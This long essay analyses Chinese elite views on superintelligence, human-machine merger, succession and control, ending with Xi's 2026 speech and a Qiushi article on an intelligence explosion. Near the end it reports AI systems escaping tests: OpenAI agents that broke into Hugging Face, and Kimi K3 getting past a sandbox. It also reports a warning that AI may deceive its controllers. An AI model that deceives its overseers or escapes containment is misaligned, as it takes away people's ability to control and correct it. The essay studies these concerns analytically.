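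In the long term, Zeng wants a machine that becomes moral on its own, ideally by developing moral intuition, empathy and altruism rather than merely following rules people impose. But this relies on the same independence that makes superintelligence dangerous, because a machine that can develop its own morality can also develop a bad one. Zeng doesn't explain how anyone would tell a good morality from a bad one in time, which may be why the interview ends with a recommendation that developers slow down.

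Zeng would accept superintelligence under some conditions, since an altruistic one is part of the "ideal vision". Zeng demands that developers put safety first and not weaken a model's guardrails to improve its performance. Zeng also opposes an arms race and says the countries most advanced in AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. One country might build the first superintelligence alone, but Zeng thinks making it safe for everyone would take international cooperation. The interview also promotes China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. Endorsing official diplomacy is normal in the *People's Daily*, so it is not much evidence of how strongly Zeng holds the other views.

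Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, thinks that intelligence and obedience conflict. Logogram quotes his view that people who want intelligent machines cannot expect complete obedience and must allow them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". On another occasion he said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines should be restricted. Together, these views imply that people should limit how intelligent they make machines, or at least that they would give up some control by going further. Huang's comparison to a spear and shield implies no such limit, because a shield can always be made stronger.

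At the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Zhang said that people had already lost control of machines, even though the machines were still rudimentary. People had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence. He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain, not that they were rebelling. He proposes a "third generation" of AI that combines the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with the learning from data that replaced them. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. This gives him a commercial reason to stress these defects, but he was making similar points well before they were fashionable.

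Like Zeng, Zhang associates the worst outcomes with consciousness, and has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a subjective consciousness. Logogram suggests that he probably means long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. If so, his warning applies to a machine with no inner experience, and is closer to the concerns of foreign safety researchers than the wording suggests. The two scientists differ over the remedy. Zhang has speculated that fully aligning a language model with humans would require giving it self-awareness, but he thinks this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not resemble human intelligence.

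In July 2025 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, signed a statement in Shanghai with Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists that warned of a related danger, that AI may deceive the people who are supposed to control it. The statement was a collective text, so it doesn't show how Yao would make the argument himself.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree rule

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, though he began to speak publicly about safety more recently. His main proposal, the "AI-45° Law", is that AI capability and safety should advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Zhou believes capability is now well ahead of safety. He introduced the idea soon after METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, published a similar graph of dangerous capabilities and protective measures. Logogram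 thinks he may have borrowed it.

The rule is hard to use as a measurement because safety and capability have no common unit, so the slope of the line depends on how someone chooses to scale the axes. It works better as a principle for dividing money and staff, but even then it doesn't say whether a laboratory that falls below the line should slow its work on capability or speed up its work on safety. It also sets no final limit on capability, so a superintelligence would satisfy the rule if safety had kept pace.

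Zhou and his co-authors also set out a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" with three layers. The first uses basic training to make a model behave roughly as intended. In the second, people can intervene in the system more precisely. In the third, the system reflects on its own actions and on its understanding of human values. Zhou and his co-authors thought OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, had partly reached the third layer. Logogram objects that some items on the ladder, such as reliable oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, are still research goals rather than usable methods.

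More recently, Zhou has called for a shift from making AI safe to making "safe AI", which means building safety in from the start. Logogram finds that his laboratory's main model in this programme, SafeWork-R1, uses much the same training as other leading language models. Still, the laboratory supports his statements by employing one of the largest groups of AI safety researchers in China and producing much of the country's best testing for dangerous capabilities.

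### Zhu Songchun and Li Deyi on machines with minds

Zhu Songchun, the director of BIGAI, also wants machines to have values, but for a different reason from Zeng's. In 2017, while still in California, Zhu mocked the excitement over deep learning and described chatbots trained on large amounts of data as idle talkers. He compared them to parrots, which repeat language without understanding it. His model of real intelligence was the crow, which can work out how to crack nuts using passing cars. It needs few examples, and its brain uses very little power.

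In Zhu's theory, an agent needs values to decide for itself what to do, and without them it can only wait for instructions. In January 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that can notice spilt milk and look for a cloth without being told. Zhu often describes this work as giving machines a "heart". The values he describes give an agent initiative, whereas Zeng wants values that restrain a machine more powerful than people. A simulated child like Tong Tong has both kinds, but a much more capable agent might have strong motives and no restraint.

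Li Deyi is a computer scientist at the Academy of Military Sciences. In *智创未来，未来已来* ("Intelligence creates the future, and the future is here"), an essay for the journal *Science and Technology Review*, Li (2026) divides human history into three cognitive revolutions. Writing and education brought about the first by letting people pass on what they knew. Modern science brought about the second over the past 500 years. In the third, which Li says is happening now, human and machine intelligence coexist, complement each other and create together.

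Li Deyi argues that human and machine intelligence are the same in nature, and that machines simply work faster. Both depend on matter, energy, structure and time, and both use energy to maintain order. A human thought takes a millisecond or more, while a machine's cycle can last a trillionth of a second, so a machine could run through all the thinking of a hundred-year life in a few seconds. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that one machine cycle does as much as one human thought. A chip performs only elementary operations in a cycle, which is far less. Li Deyi also cites the calculation of pi, a task that depends almost entirely on speed. The mathematician Zu Chongzhi worked out pi to seven decimal places around the year 500, and computers had reached a trillion places by 2011.

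Li Deyi concludes from this that machines will surpass human intelligence, as they have surpassed human strength, and that this will become normal. He also wants researchers to develop machines that interact, learn and grow by themselves. That amounts to superintelligence and autonomous evolution, although he doesn't use the word "superintelligence" in the essay.

It is less clear that Li Deyi wants humans to change. The essay predicts longer lives and expects people to become "creators" as robots take over their work, but it doesn't propose implants or merging with machines. On immortality, it says that a soul survives only in writing and in the memory of the living. Its slogan for the new relationship between humans and machines, *zhi zhi yu gong* (智智与共), adapts a well-known saying by the sociologist Fei Xiaotong about cultures that appreciate one another and flourish together. Fei's saying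 assumes that each culture remains itself, which suggests that the slogan means coexisting rather than merging.

Li Deyi writes that other living things and the universe could exist even without humanity. In context, this is a point about the limits of human perception, and the next lines say that people remain rooted in nature and will have to adapt. In translation, a reader looking for successionism could easily mistake it for indifference to human extinction. The essay contains no military argument, though Li's employer might lead readers to assume one. It borrows two of the leadership's favourite phrases, "new quality productive forces" and great changes on the scale of a century, but such phrases are common in Chinese academic writing.

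### The technology visions for 2049

The most explicit of these texts on superintelligence is a collective work, *Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049*. Yang Yuliang, a former head of Fudan University and an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presented it in December 2025 at the Tengchong Scientists Forum in Yunnan. The organisers spent two years bringing together scientists, industry experts and partners, and also drew on interviews with specialists from around the world. Yang called it China's first systematic attempt to set out such a view of the future. *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049*, a long summary in English, stresses that the document reflects the views of one organised group of contributors and is not an official position.

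The first of its ten visions is the passage from AGI to superintelligence. The contributors treat self-evolution as essential to AGI. They argue that it cannot develop in a purely digital setting because a machine must act in the physical world, sense force and temperature, and learn by trial and error. They expect early AGI prototypes in industry by 2030, partial self-evolution by 2035, and superintelligence by 2049, with breakthroughs that would take humans decades. The order is a little odd because the prototypes appear five years before a feature the contributors call essential, though perhaps a prototype doesn't need every feature of AGI.

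The final date, 2049, probably reflects the centenary of the People's Republic more than a technical estimate. General-purpose robots, flying cars and reliable quantum computers are all due to mature in the same year, so the forecast is better read as a list of ambitions with a common deadline.

Unlike the AI+ policy, the 2049 document uses "human-machine symbiosis" literally. Its contributors expect brain-computer interfaces to carry signals in both directions and bring human and machine intelligence closer together. After 2049, continuous recording of neural signals would let people interact directly with digital space, through what the contributors call shared perception and emotional resonance. They also forecast that by 2035 doctors could edit networks of genes involved in ageing, and that by 2049 medicine would focus mainly on extending healthy life.

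These aims are transhumanist, even if the contributors don't use the word. They are not successionist, because the contributors present AI as a way to strengthen human thought and decision-making, not to replace human agency. Nobody in the summary proposes a pause. The contributors raise worries about privacy, dignity and inequality, and insist on "technology for good" without defining it closely. They say much less about whether people could control a superintelligence, which Liu and colleagues focused on in 2021 and Zeng focused on only two months after the Tengchong forum.

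### Have any science officials endorsed these ideas?

No serving science official is on record as endorsing superintelligence or the merger of humans and machines, and there is little evidence that former officials have endorsed either. Officials have heard arguments on both sides of the AI debate, but this does not commit them to either side. A lecture in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* divides opinion into an "angel camp", which expects AI to transform industry, medicine and education for the better, and a "devil camp", which considers it more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

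Wu Zhaohui is the most plausible candidate for a transhumanist outlook. Before becoming a vice-minister of science and technology, he was a computer scientist and the president of Zhejiang University, where his research included "cyborg intelligence", the combination of living brains with computers. In one series of experiments, the Zhejiang group helped rats through mazes by sending signals to electrodes in their brains. In *Technologies for brain sciences*, Wu and Pan (2015) described the close combination of brain science and information technology as an important trend, and listed brain-machine fusion and hybrid intelligence among their keywords. "Fusion" here names a field of research. A scientist can connect a rat to a computer, or a paralysed patient to a robotic arm, without believing that healthy people should merge with machines.

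A later article on the news site Huanqiu comes closer to Huang's language about a superbrain. The byline gives only the author's posts, academician and president of Zhejiang University, which match Wu's at the time. The author calls an "artificial super brain" a beautiful vision and hopes that brain-inspired computing will help to achieve it, but most of the passage is about how far away it is. The largest brain-inspired systems had reached 100 million neurons, about as many as a mouse has, while a human brain has 60 to 100 billion. Scientists also did not know how signals between neurons produce emotion, decisions or language. The author hopes for a powerful computer modelled on the brain and does not suggest that it should govern, absorb or replace people. If Wu wrote the article, he was a university president promoting a field in which his university was a leader, and he had not yet held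 any post at the ministry.

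## Is there a shared transhumanist outlook?

If these executives and scientists shared a transhumanist outlook, we would expect many of them to want people to enhance themselves or merge with machines. The table compares what each has said with the four claims. "Yes" means the speaker has made the claim or clearly implied it, and "no" means the speaker's stated position rules it out.

| Speaker | Superintelligence will come | It would be good | Humans should enhance themselves or merge with machines | AI may replace humanity |
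|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddie Wu | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tang Jie | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Huang Tiejun | Yes | Yes in 2015; not by default in 2021 | Yes | No |
| Zeng Yi | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Zhang Bo | Not stated | No | Not stated | No |
| Li Deyi | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zhang Peng, Liang Wenfeng, Liu Shengyu, Ren Zhengfei, Tencent's chief AI scientist | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
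| Zhou Bowen, Zhu Songchun, Andrew Yao, Wu Zhaohui | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Contributors to the 2049 visions (a group) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the 15 individuals, only Huang holds the third claim, though the contributors to the 2049 visions hold it as a group. Nobody holds the fourth.

Some of the entries are close calls. Tang gets a "yes" for calling superintelligence a goal, which implies that it is worth having. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, said in September 2025 that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025). That would not be superintelligence in the usual sense. Liu Shengyu dreaded a "machine ascension" confined to a tiny minority, but it is unclear whether Liu would object to one open to everybody.

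The many blanks are weak evidence. Journalists and translators tend to pick striking remarks, so transhumanist ones ought to be over-represented here, but political limits have the opposite effect. Nicholas Bequelin, a China specialist at Yale Law School, writes in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that the authorities strictly control the media and universities and allow no challenge to the Party's monopoly on power. Even an indirect remark can cause trouble. Afra Wang, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, recalls that the head of the delivery company Meituan came under scrutiny for posting a Tang dynasty poem that some read as criticism of the state. An executive who privately thought that machines should succeed humanity would gain little by saying so. These statements can show that an idea is in circulation and that someone managed to publish it, but not how many people believe it.

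### Merger and succession outside the laboratories

The plainest call for humans to merge with AI comes from Tianqiao Chen, founder of the Chinese online-games company Shanda. His essay, which zhangxinyue (2025) posted on TMTPost in December 2025, also appears online as Tanka's *Ontological Entanglement in the Silicon Age*. Chen calls it a "physical certainty" that AI will surpass humanity, and he rejects the alternatives to merging. People could retire and live as the machine's pets, but he argues that owners keep pets out of emotional need, and a machine that only optimises would treat people as waste. They could stop development, but whoever hesitated would give a rival the advantage. They could fight, but that would teach the machine to treat them as an obstacle. He concludes that only "ontological fusion" is left.

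In Chen's version, fusion happens mostly inside the machine. Developers would rewrite the record of human history in the first person, so that an AI remembered wars and persecutions as its own experience. They would also build heavy penalties for human suffering into the system that scores its choices. This amounts to a proposal for giving AI human values, and it is doubtful because a model that has learned to write "I suffered" may have learned only a way of writing. Chen is also too quick to dismiss stopping, since rivals who fear each other can sometimes reach an agreement, and Zeng recommends international cooperation. Near the end, Chen imagines that human bodies may not survive in space, or that people may choose a digital existence, and says that neither matters if the human will lives on. This view comes close to the fourth claim.

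The novelist Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, came closer still in an October 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*. According to Chen Xi's Global Times report, *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* (2026), Liu said that evolution had prepared humans for the Earth and not for the universe, and that AI pointed to the future of the Earth's civilisation. He added: "That future may not belong to humans, but it is still meaningful." A successionist would agree that value can survive without people.

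Liu is less resigned in the rest of the interview. He doubted that AI would suddenly overtake humanity and transform every political and economic system. He thought people still had options, including brain-computer interfaces, and said "If we cannot beat it, we can join it". He said that if humans stayed as they were while AI advanced rapidly, AI would become the alien and survival would be the first question. He also wants people, not only probes, to reach Mars and the moons of Jupiter. Liu seems to find replacement bearable without wanting it. Printing his remark doesn't make it the newspaper's position, since eight months earlier one of its commentators had interviewed Zeng about slowing down.

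The writer Zhang Xiaoyu similarly treats AI as the continuation of civilisation. This view is successionist if he means that civilisation consists of knowledge alone, since people would then be dispensable, but not if he means that machines will carry human knowledge further while people go on living beside them.

### Marxist and philosophical objections

Much Chinese criticism of radical technological optimism is aimed at Silicon Valley. China Policy's *'accelerationism'* summarises an article by analysts at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, a state policy institute. The analysts define accelerationism as the belief that technology is the main driver of social change and that developers should advance it fast enough to break up existing social structures. They link it to Elon Musk's support for Donald Trump and warn that it threatens to dehumanise people. China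 Policy suggests that the article is also a veiled criticism of Beijing's habit of treating technological supremacy as a patriotic duty. This reading is possible but hard to confirm, because such criticism would have to be well hidden to be safe. Cowhig (2026), in *Preventing AI Doomsday?*, points to an explicitly Marxist critique from 2023 that was also a response to ideas from Silicon Valley.

Chinese Marxists who write about human enhancement are less hostile to it than one might expect. *Critique and Transcendence of Technology* replies to James Steinhoff, who looks for common ground between Marxism and transhumanism. The paper links enhancement to unequal distribution and sharper class divisions, and makes social harmony the final test of whether a technology is acceptable. But it proposes guiding enhancement rather than forbidding it. A transhumanist who wanted implants for everyone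 could accept most of the paper's position.

In *Marxist Transhumanism?*, the Canadian philosopher Noonan (2021) goes further and calls the combination of Marxism and transhumanism incoherent. He grants that Marxists and transhumanists both believe that human beings transform themselves. But he argues that transhumanists want to escape the needs of organic life and ultimately bring about a superintelligence, while socialists want to end the suffering that capitalism causes by changing institutions and values. His objection is strong against anyone who makes superintelligence the goal, but weaker against someone who only wants people to live longer or think faster.

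Wang Weiguang, a Marxist philosopher and former president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes the more basic argument that AI does not really think as people do. In a 2026 article that Cowhig (2026) translated in *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*, he describes human thought as a product of social and historical practice. He argues that it has a history, passes through a culture and belongs to a self-aware subject, and that AI has none of these features. He nevertheless accepts that AI can greatly surpass human thought and will replace it in a growing range of activities. But he thinks AI will have difficulty replacing human thought completely, because human thought also keeps developing.

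So the argument doesn't rule out superintelligence, which requires ability but not self-awareness. Wang Weiguang also says that humanity will surely be able to control AI because it can create it. This doesn't follow, as Zhang Bo's complaint about neural networks shows.

Yang Qingfeng (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, challenges a different assumption in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI and an ontological inquiry"). Many people assume that progress from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence is a series of better tools, with programmable computers at an early stage and today's language models at a later one. Yang thinks this progression has breaks. At one, AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent. At another, it becomes a knower, with experience that doesn't come from a human body. The last break concerns existence. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang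 had written that superintelligence would bring an "upgrade of existence", meaning a new way of living. Yang prefers "leap", because "upgrade" still implies continuity.

This is an objection to the smooth path that Wu described, but not to superintelligence. Yang says that philosophers should treat superintelligence as a real object rather than a fantasy, and warns that it could end human life. Yang proposes a contract between humans and superintelligence, arguing in part that interaction with machines already strengthens people's bodies and minds. Yang imagines an AI that holds humanity as its highest end and switches itself off when people ask, much as a person might make a sacrifice. Yang also suggests that people may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God, but offers no way to check whether it deserves that trust.

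Yang (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, argues that superintelligence might solve problems about existence that people cannot, and that scholars who dismiss the subject as hype or entertainment overlook this possibility. Yang is warier of enhancement. The 2025 paper describes a technological superman whose body keeps getting stronger while the spirit stays weak, the opposite of the superman Yang finds in Nietzsche.

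Other philosophers expect humans and AI to live side by side. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma argue that AI could in principle be conscious, because consciousness may depend on how a system functions rather than what it is made of. They use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could form a harmonious society. Like Li Deyi's slogan about coexistence, their proposal leaves both humans and AI intact.

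### Why official doctrine fits badly with transhumanism

Marxists judge development by what it does for people. Marx's ideal was the free and all-round development of every individual, and the Party describes its own policies as centred on the people. Replacing human beings with something better would conflict with this standard, because development would no longer serve people. Enhancing human beings is easier to reconcile with it, since an enhanced person is still one of the people, but an enhancement that only the rich could buy would create a new ruling class.

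The Party also treats technology as a productive force, something that people use to create wealth. Deng Xiaoping built his reforms on this idea, and Bequelin writes that the language used for AI in China still follows it. The Chinese word for "artificial" combines the characters for "person" and "work", which makes AI sound like a product of human labour. According to *China's Civilizational AI Project*, the government added data as a fifth factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. People own and use all of these, so a superintelligence with purposes of its own would not belong among them. Yang says that the description of AI as a tool will collapse once machines learn directly from the real world.

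China's leaders also have practical reasons to reject the fourth claim, whatever they think of the philosophy, because the Party claims to guide history. Bequelin argues that because the Party claims to lead everything, it must also answer for what AI does to society. Western officials and companies, by contrast, can blame technical complexity or foreign competition. If a machine governed better than the Party, people could ask why the Party should lead at all. The Party would also be responsible for damage it couldn't prevent if nobody could govern the machine.

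### The case that doctrine leaves room

Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, has nevertheless made the third claim, that humanity should take charge of its own evolution, in the name of humanism. Han (2019) published *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence") in *Social Sciences in China*, one of the country's leading state journals, which later published Yang's paper too. Han says that genetic engineering, implants and brain-computer interfaces are already changing what a human being is, and that humanism should help the change along.

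Han asks readers to imagine that the first modern humans had shared today's fears. They might have worried that cooked food would change their bodies and perhaps make some of them much cleverer than others, that houses would destroy their way of life, and that clothes would give their wearers an unfair advantage in the cold. Han argues that if they had refused all three, nobody would be here today. Han concludes that anyone proud of civilisation has already approved of humans outgrowing their former state. In Han's view, opponents such as the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas mistake one stage of humanity for its final form.

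Han also argues that people can use the better machines they build to improve themselves. In Han's view, pessimists conclude that people will lose to superintelligence because they assume, without saying so, that AI will improve without limit while people stay exactly as they are.

Han acknowledges that someone could put a back door into an implant and control the wearer's brain. If people could swap sets of memories, one body might hold several identities, or several bodies might share one, and existing ideas of free will and legal responsibility would fail. Han says the remedy for inequality is to give everyone access to the technology, not to ban it.

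The argument is a better objection to banning enhancement than to concerns about the danger from AI. Cooking and clothing spread over many generations, while an AI that rewrites its own software could change in weeks. Han's strongest reason for optimism is that humans still design AI and decide its direction, which would no longer be true under recursive self-improvement. Han recognizes the difference between a tool and an agent, and even objects to translating "general" in AGI as *tongyong* because the word sounds too passive for something that acts for itself.

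Other parts of official culture point the same way. Marxists believe that history moves forward as productive forces grow, and Chinese citizens have seen such growth. Bequelin notes that output per person rose nearly fiftyfold in about four decades. People with that experience may find it easy to believe that the next technology will improve them too. The phrase "human-machine symbiosis" is vague enough to cover anything from a better office assistant to a neural implant. The Washington Times (2025) reported a similar split over Chinese research on linking brains to computers. Some people take talk of convergence to mean that AI will become more like humans, and others expect a literal merger that ends the distinction between humans and AI.

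So doctrine rules out much less than it first seems to. It is hard to reconcile with AI replacing humanity, but it could accommodate human enhancement if the state directed the work and everyone could share the benefits. The Chinese Marxist critics take roughly the same position. A Chinese transhumanism is therefore possible, but this doesn't show that officials have adopted one.

### Chinese, shared or borrowed?

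The idea of merging with AI was familiar in Western laboratories before most of these statements appeared. Afra Wang quotes the journalist Parmy Olson, who writes that in the early days of the London laboratory DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg moved in circles that hoped to merge as many people as possible with AGI. Chinese writers on superintelligence draw heavily on Western authors. Han cites Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Logogram notes that Huang closed his 2015 essay with a sentence by Alan Turing, which Huang had translated into Classical Chinese.

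Transhumanist ideas in China also have local sources. Ni's *Reimagining Daoist Alchemy, Decolonizing Transhumanism* describes "immortality cultivation" novels, a fantasy genre that mixes Chinese alchemy with modern science. The novels show that Chinese readers can imagine outgrowing the body without borrowing the idea from Silicon Valley, but enjoying such a story doesn't mean that a reader wants an implant.

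China's technology enthusiasts often dream of something other than transhumanism. *First, Dig the Latrines* compares the rationalists around Yudkowsky with the Industrial Party, a loose Chinese network of engineers, students and online commentators. In the network's favourite novel, which many people wrote together, 500 modern Chinese people travel back to the Ming dynasty to start an industrial revolution on the island of Hainan. The rationalists worry about how to reason well, while the Industrial Party thinks about engineering and how society organises production. A person can believe passionately in industrial technology without any interest in changing human nature.

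Afra Wang argues more broadly that Silicon Valley treats technology as a force with a direction of its own, while Chinese technologists treat it as a tool. She finds no Chinese equivalent of Yudkowsky, who has spent years warning that AI could destroy humanity. This is a fair description of company founders, but Zeng and Zhang Bo have made such warnings part of their public work.

The technical approach differs too. Qian describes the Chinese preference for learning through physical contact with the world as "closer to building a human from the ground up" than to building a superbrain made of code. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University expects a further biological layer after robots. The preference for physical learning is no sign of transhumanism, because developers can make machines more human without altering people. Qian attributes it partly to China having plenty of factories and too few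 advanced chips.

A distinct Chinese transhumanism is therefore the least likely explanation for what Huang, Chen and Han have written. They took most of their ideas about superintelligence and merger from international discussions. Chinese writers add mainly political ideas, such as the demand that enhancement serve social harmony, and some make that demand to restrain the technology.

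## What the leadership, the Party press and the regulators say about control

Official doctrine could accommodate human enhancement, but when China's leaders discuss advanced AI, they talk about control. They usually use the word *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), which has two meanings that foreign readers can easily confuse. It can mean that people can direct a machine and stop it. In the set phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控, "independent and controllable"), it means that China makes a technology itself, so that no foreign supplier can cut it off. An official who calls for controllable AI may therefore be worried about American export controls rather than about losing control of machines.

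### Xi Jinping, 2018 to 2026

At the Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018, Xi asked officials to assess the technology's potential risks, protect the public interest and national security, and keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He named neither AGI nor superintelligence, and nothing in the wording suggests that he was thinking of AI escaping human control. The same phrase could apply to faulty medical devices or leaks of personal data. At the time, the best language models could barely write a coherent page.

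Xi used the three adjectives again at the second session, in April 2025, and this time he told officials to act on them by writing laws and ethical rules and building systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted an "independent and controllable" base of hardware and software, so both meanings of *kekong* appear in the same speech. The official account again mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Because Xi was talking to the Politburo, the account is better evidence of the leadership's own concerns than a conference speech would be, although officials still chose what to publish.

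That autumn, Xi told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction", according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI. "Fair" here mostly concerns which countries benefit. In the passages the newsletter quotes, he mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

In January 2026 Xi called AI "epoch-making". That phrase doesn't refer to AGI or superintelligence either, and it doesn't imply them, since people also use it to describe steam power and electricity.

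Xi's most direct statement came on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should "always remain under human control", according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. The word "human" removes the ambiguity in *kekong*, because whether a chip is made in China or America has no bearing on whether it is under human control. This is the first of these speeches in which Xi is clearly talking about the relationship between people and machines.

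Control was only one part of the speech, in which Xi made four points, on open development, awareness of risk, exchange between civilisations and global governance. In the second, he asked for close attention to "intrinsic and derivative risks". Xinhua, the state news agency, had used the same distinction two days earlier in a survey of AI governance. Its intrinsic risks were models that make things up and models that nobody can explain, while its derivative risks included misuse and laws that lag behind the technology. Xi's "intrinsic" therefore need not refer to machines with goals of their own.

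Xinhua's commentator explained the speech to Chinese readers the same day. Much as Eddie Wu had at Alibaba's conference, the commentator asked how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think, and answered that AI should be humanity's "trusted tool". Zeng Yi had called AGI a "tool" but thought superintelligence would be a life-like entity. If the leadership means what its commentator wrote, the kind of superintelligence Zeng describes would be unacceptable because it would not be a tool. No senior official has drawn that conclusion in public.

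The commentator also wants "the common values of all humanity" to shape the values of AI. This line belongs to Xi's point about civilisations, where the worry is that AI might reduce the world's cultural diversity. It is easy to misread as a reference to alignment, the foreign research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The two concerns differ, because a model could pursue exactly those goals and still worry Beijing if it reflected American assumptions.

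Neither the commentary nor the passages of the speech that Xinhua and *Qiushi* quote contain the terms AGI or superintelligence. Censorship is not a good explanation, since Xi could use a word that the Party's main newspaper puts in a headline. On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* had printed the Chinese text of its conversation with Zeng under a headline asking why the whole world was paying attention to superintelligence. Xi may think the idea too speculative, or may not want officials to treat it as a target. The omission fits both explanations, so it can't support the claim that he privately aims at superintelligence.

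### Ding Xuexiang at Davos and Li Qiang in Shanghai

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that he warned about unrestrained competition in AI. Ding also compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver who can't trust them can't accelerate with confidence. In his comparison, the purpose of good brakes is to let the driver go faster. He was not asking anybody to slow down, though American safety researchers have quoted the remark with approval.

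Premier Li Qiang opened the Shanghai conference in July 2025. He said that people should use and control technology, however it changed, and that countries needed to agree on a balance between development and security. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Neither Ding nor Li endorsed superintelligence. Both spoke mainly to foreign guests and used the danger from AI as a reason for countries to cooperate on terms that suited China.

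Chinese diplomats had been asking for human control of AI for some time before Xi did so in Shanghai. In October 2023 China issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals to other governments, which mentions risks that are hard to foresee and calls for more controllable AI. A few weeks later Wu Zhaohui, then the vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the first international summit on AI safety, in Britain. Wu's research on rats and electrodes made him the likeliest transhumanist in government, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, he cited the Initiative and called for AI to remain under human control.

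This history supports reading "human control" as diplomatic language. Officials used the phrase with foreign audiences almost three years before Xi said it in Shanghai, where many of the listeners were also foreign.

### *Qiushi* on an intelligence explosion

*Qiushi*, whose readers are mainly Party members and officials, published a much stronger statement in its issue of 16 November 2026. In an article on the practical challenges of global AI governance, a writer called Qing Yuan (青原) says that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. The article adds that in an intelligence explosion AI "may develop goals inconsistent with human expectations", and that there could even be "major safety risks that threaten human survival".

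Qing Yuan's wording is more cautious for the more serious dangers, presenting the signs of escape as a fact, the unwanted goals as a possibility, and the threat to survival as a more remote possibility. Qing Yuan names no incident, but two from that summer fit the description. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, according to AsiaOne, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got past the barriers of a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute.

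The warning comes at the end of a paragraph about risks that cross borders. Qing Yuan first describes forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons whose algorithms could misjudge a situation and escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can handle such risks alone. Human extinction is thus one of several reasons offered for global governance, and this argument also supports the organisation that Li Qiang proposed, which opened in Shanghai in 2026.

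Qing Yuan does not want AI development to slow down, as jacquesthibs also notes, although someone who really expected an intelligence explosion might. In the article, Qing Yuan complains that governance is too slow, because negotiators can take years to agree on a single technical standard and advanced agents already evolve in ways that traditional tests can't predict. Qing Yuan proposes speeding governance up by using AI to find vulnerabilities, detect forgeries and assess risks, so that innovation and risk control advance together. Like Zhou Bowen's similar 45-degree rule, this proposal doesn't cover what should happen if control falls behind anyway. Qing Yuan also calls for red lines that nobody may cross but doesn't list any.

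The plan for international cooperation is also milder than the warning. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it postpones cooperation on the one danger that Qing Yuan says could threaten human survival, and an intelligence explosion might happen before enough trust develops.

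Nothing in the article suggests merging with machines. Qing Yuan quotes the saying by Fei Xiaotong that Li Deyi adapted to describe the coexistence of human and machine intelligence, but applies it to human cultures, as Fei did. The article closes by comparing AI to a "thousand-li horse", a legendary steed that can cover hundreds of kilometres in a day, which the reader is meant to ride.

The journal lists no post or institution for Qing Yuan, which suggests a pen name. Party publications often use pen names for articles by groups of editors or officials. *Qiushi*'s best-known one, Qiu Shi (秋石), sounds almost the same as the journal's title. A collective pen name would give the article more weight than a professor's byline, but less than the name of a senior official, who would be answerable for it. We don't know who wrote under the name, so we can't say which department, if any, approved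 the sentence about survival.

Matt Sheehan judged this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. That is convincing as a claim about the outlet, but the language itself was less new. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website had already mentioned risks to human survival, as discussed below in the history of the Safety Governance Framework. The rival reading, that the journal was expressing only its own view, is formally right because no official has to act on a *Qiushi* article. But the passage was more deliberate than that reading suggests. Qing Yuan repeats Xi's line about keeping AI under human control and presents the whole article as a way of carrying out Xi's July speech.

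On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website also reissued the part of the article about dangers, including the sentence on human survival, and published a companion piece with the remedies. Neither includes the middle of the original, in which Qing Yuan attacks unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. The editors kept the warning but dropped much of the complaint about other countries, which makes it unlikely that the warning was there only to support the complaint.

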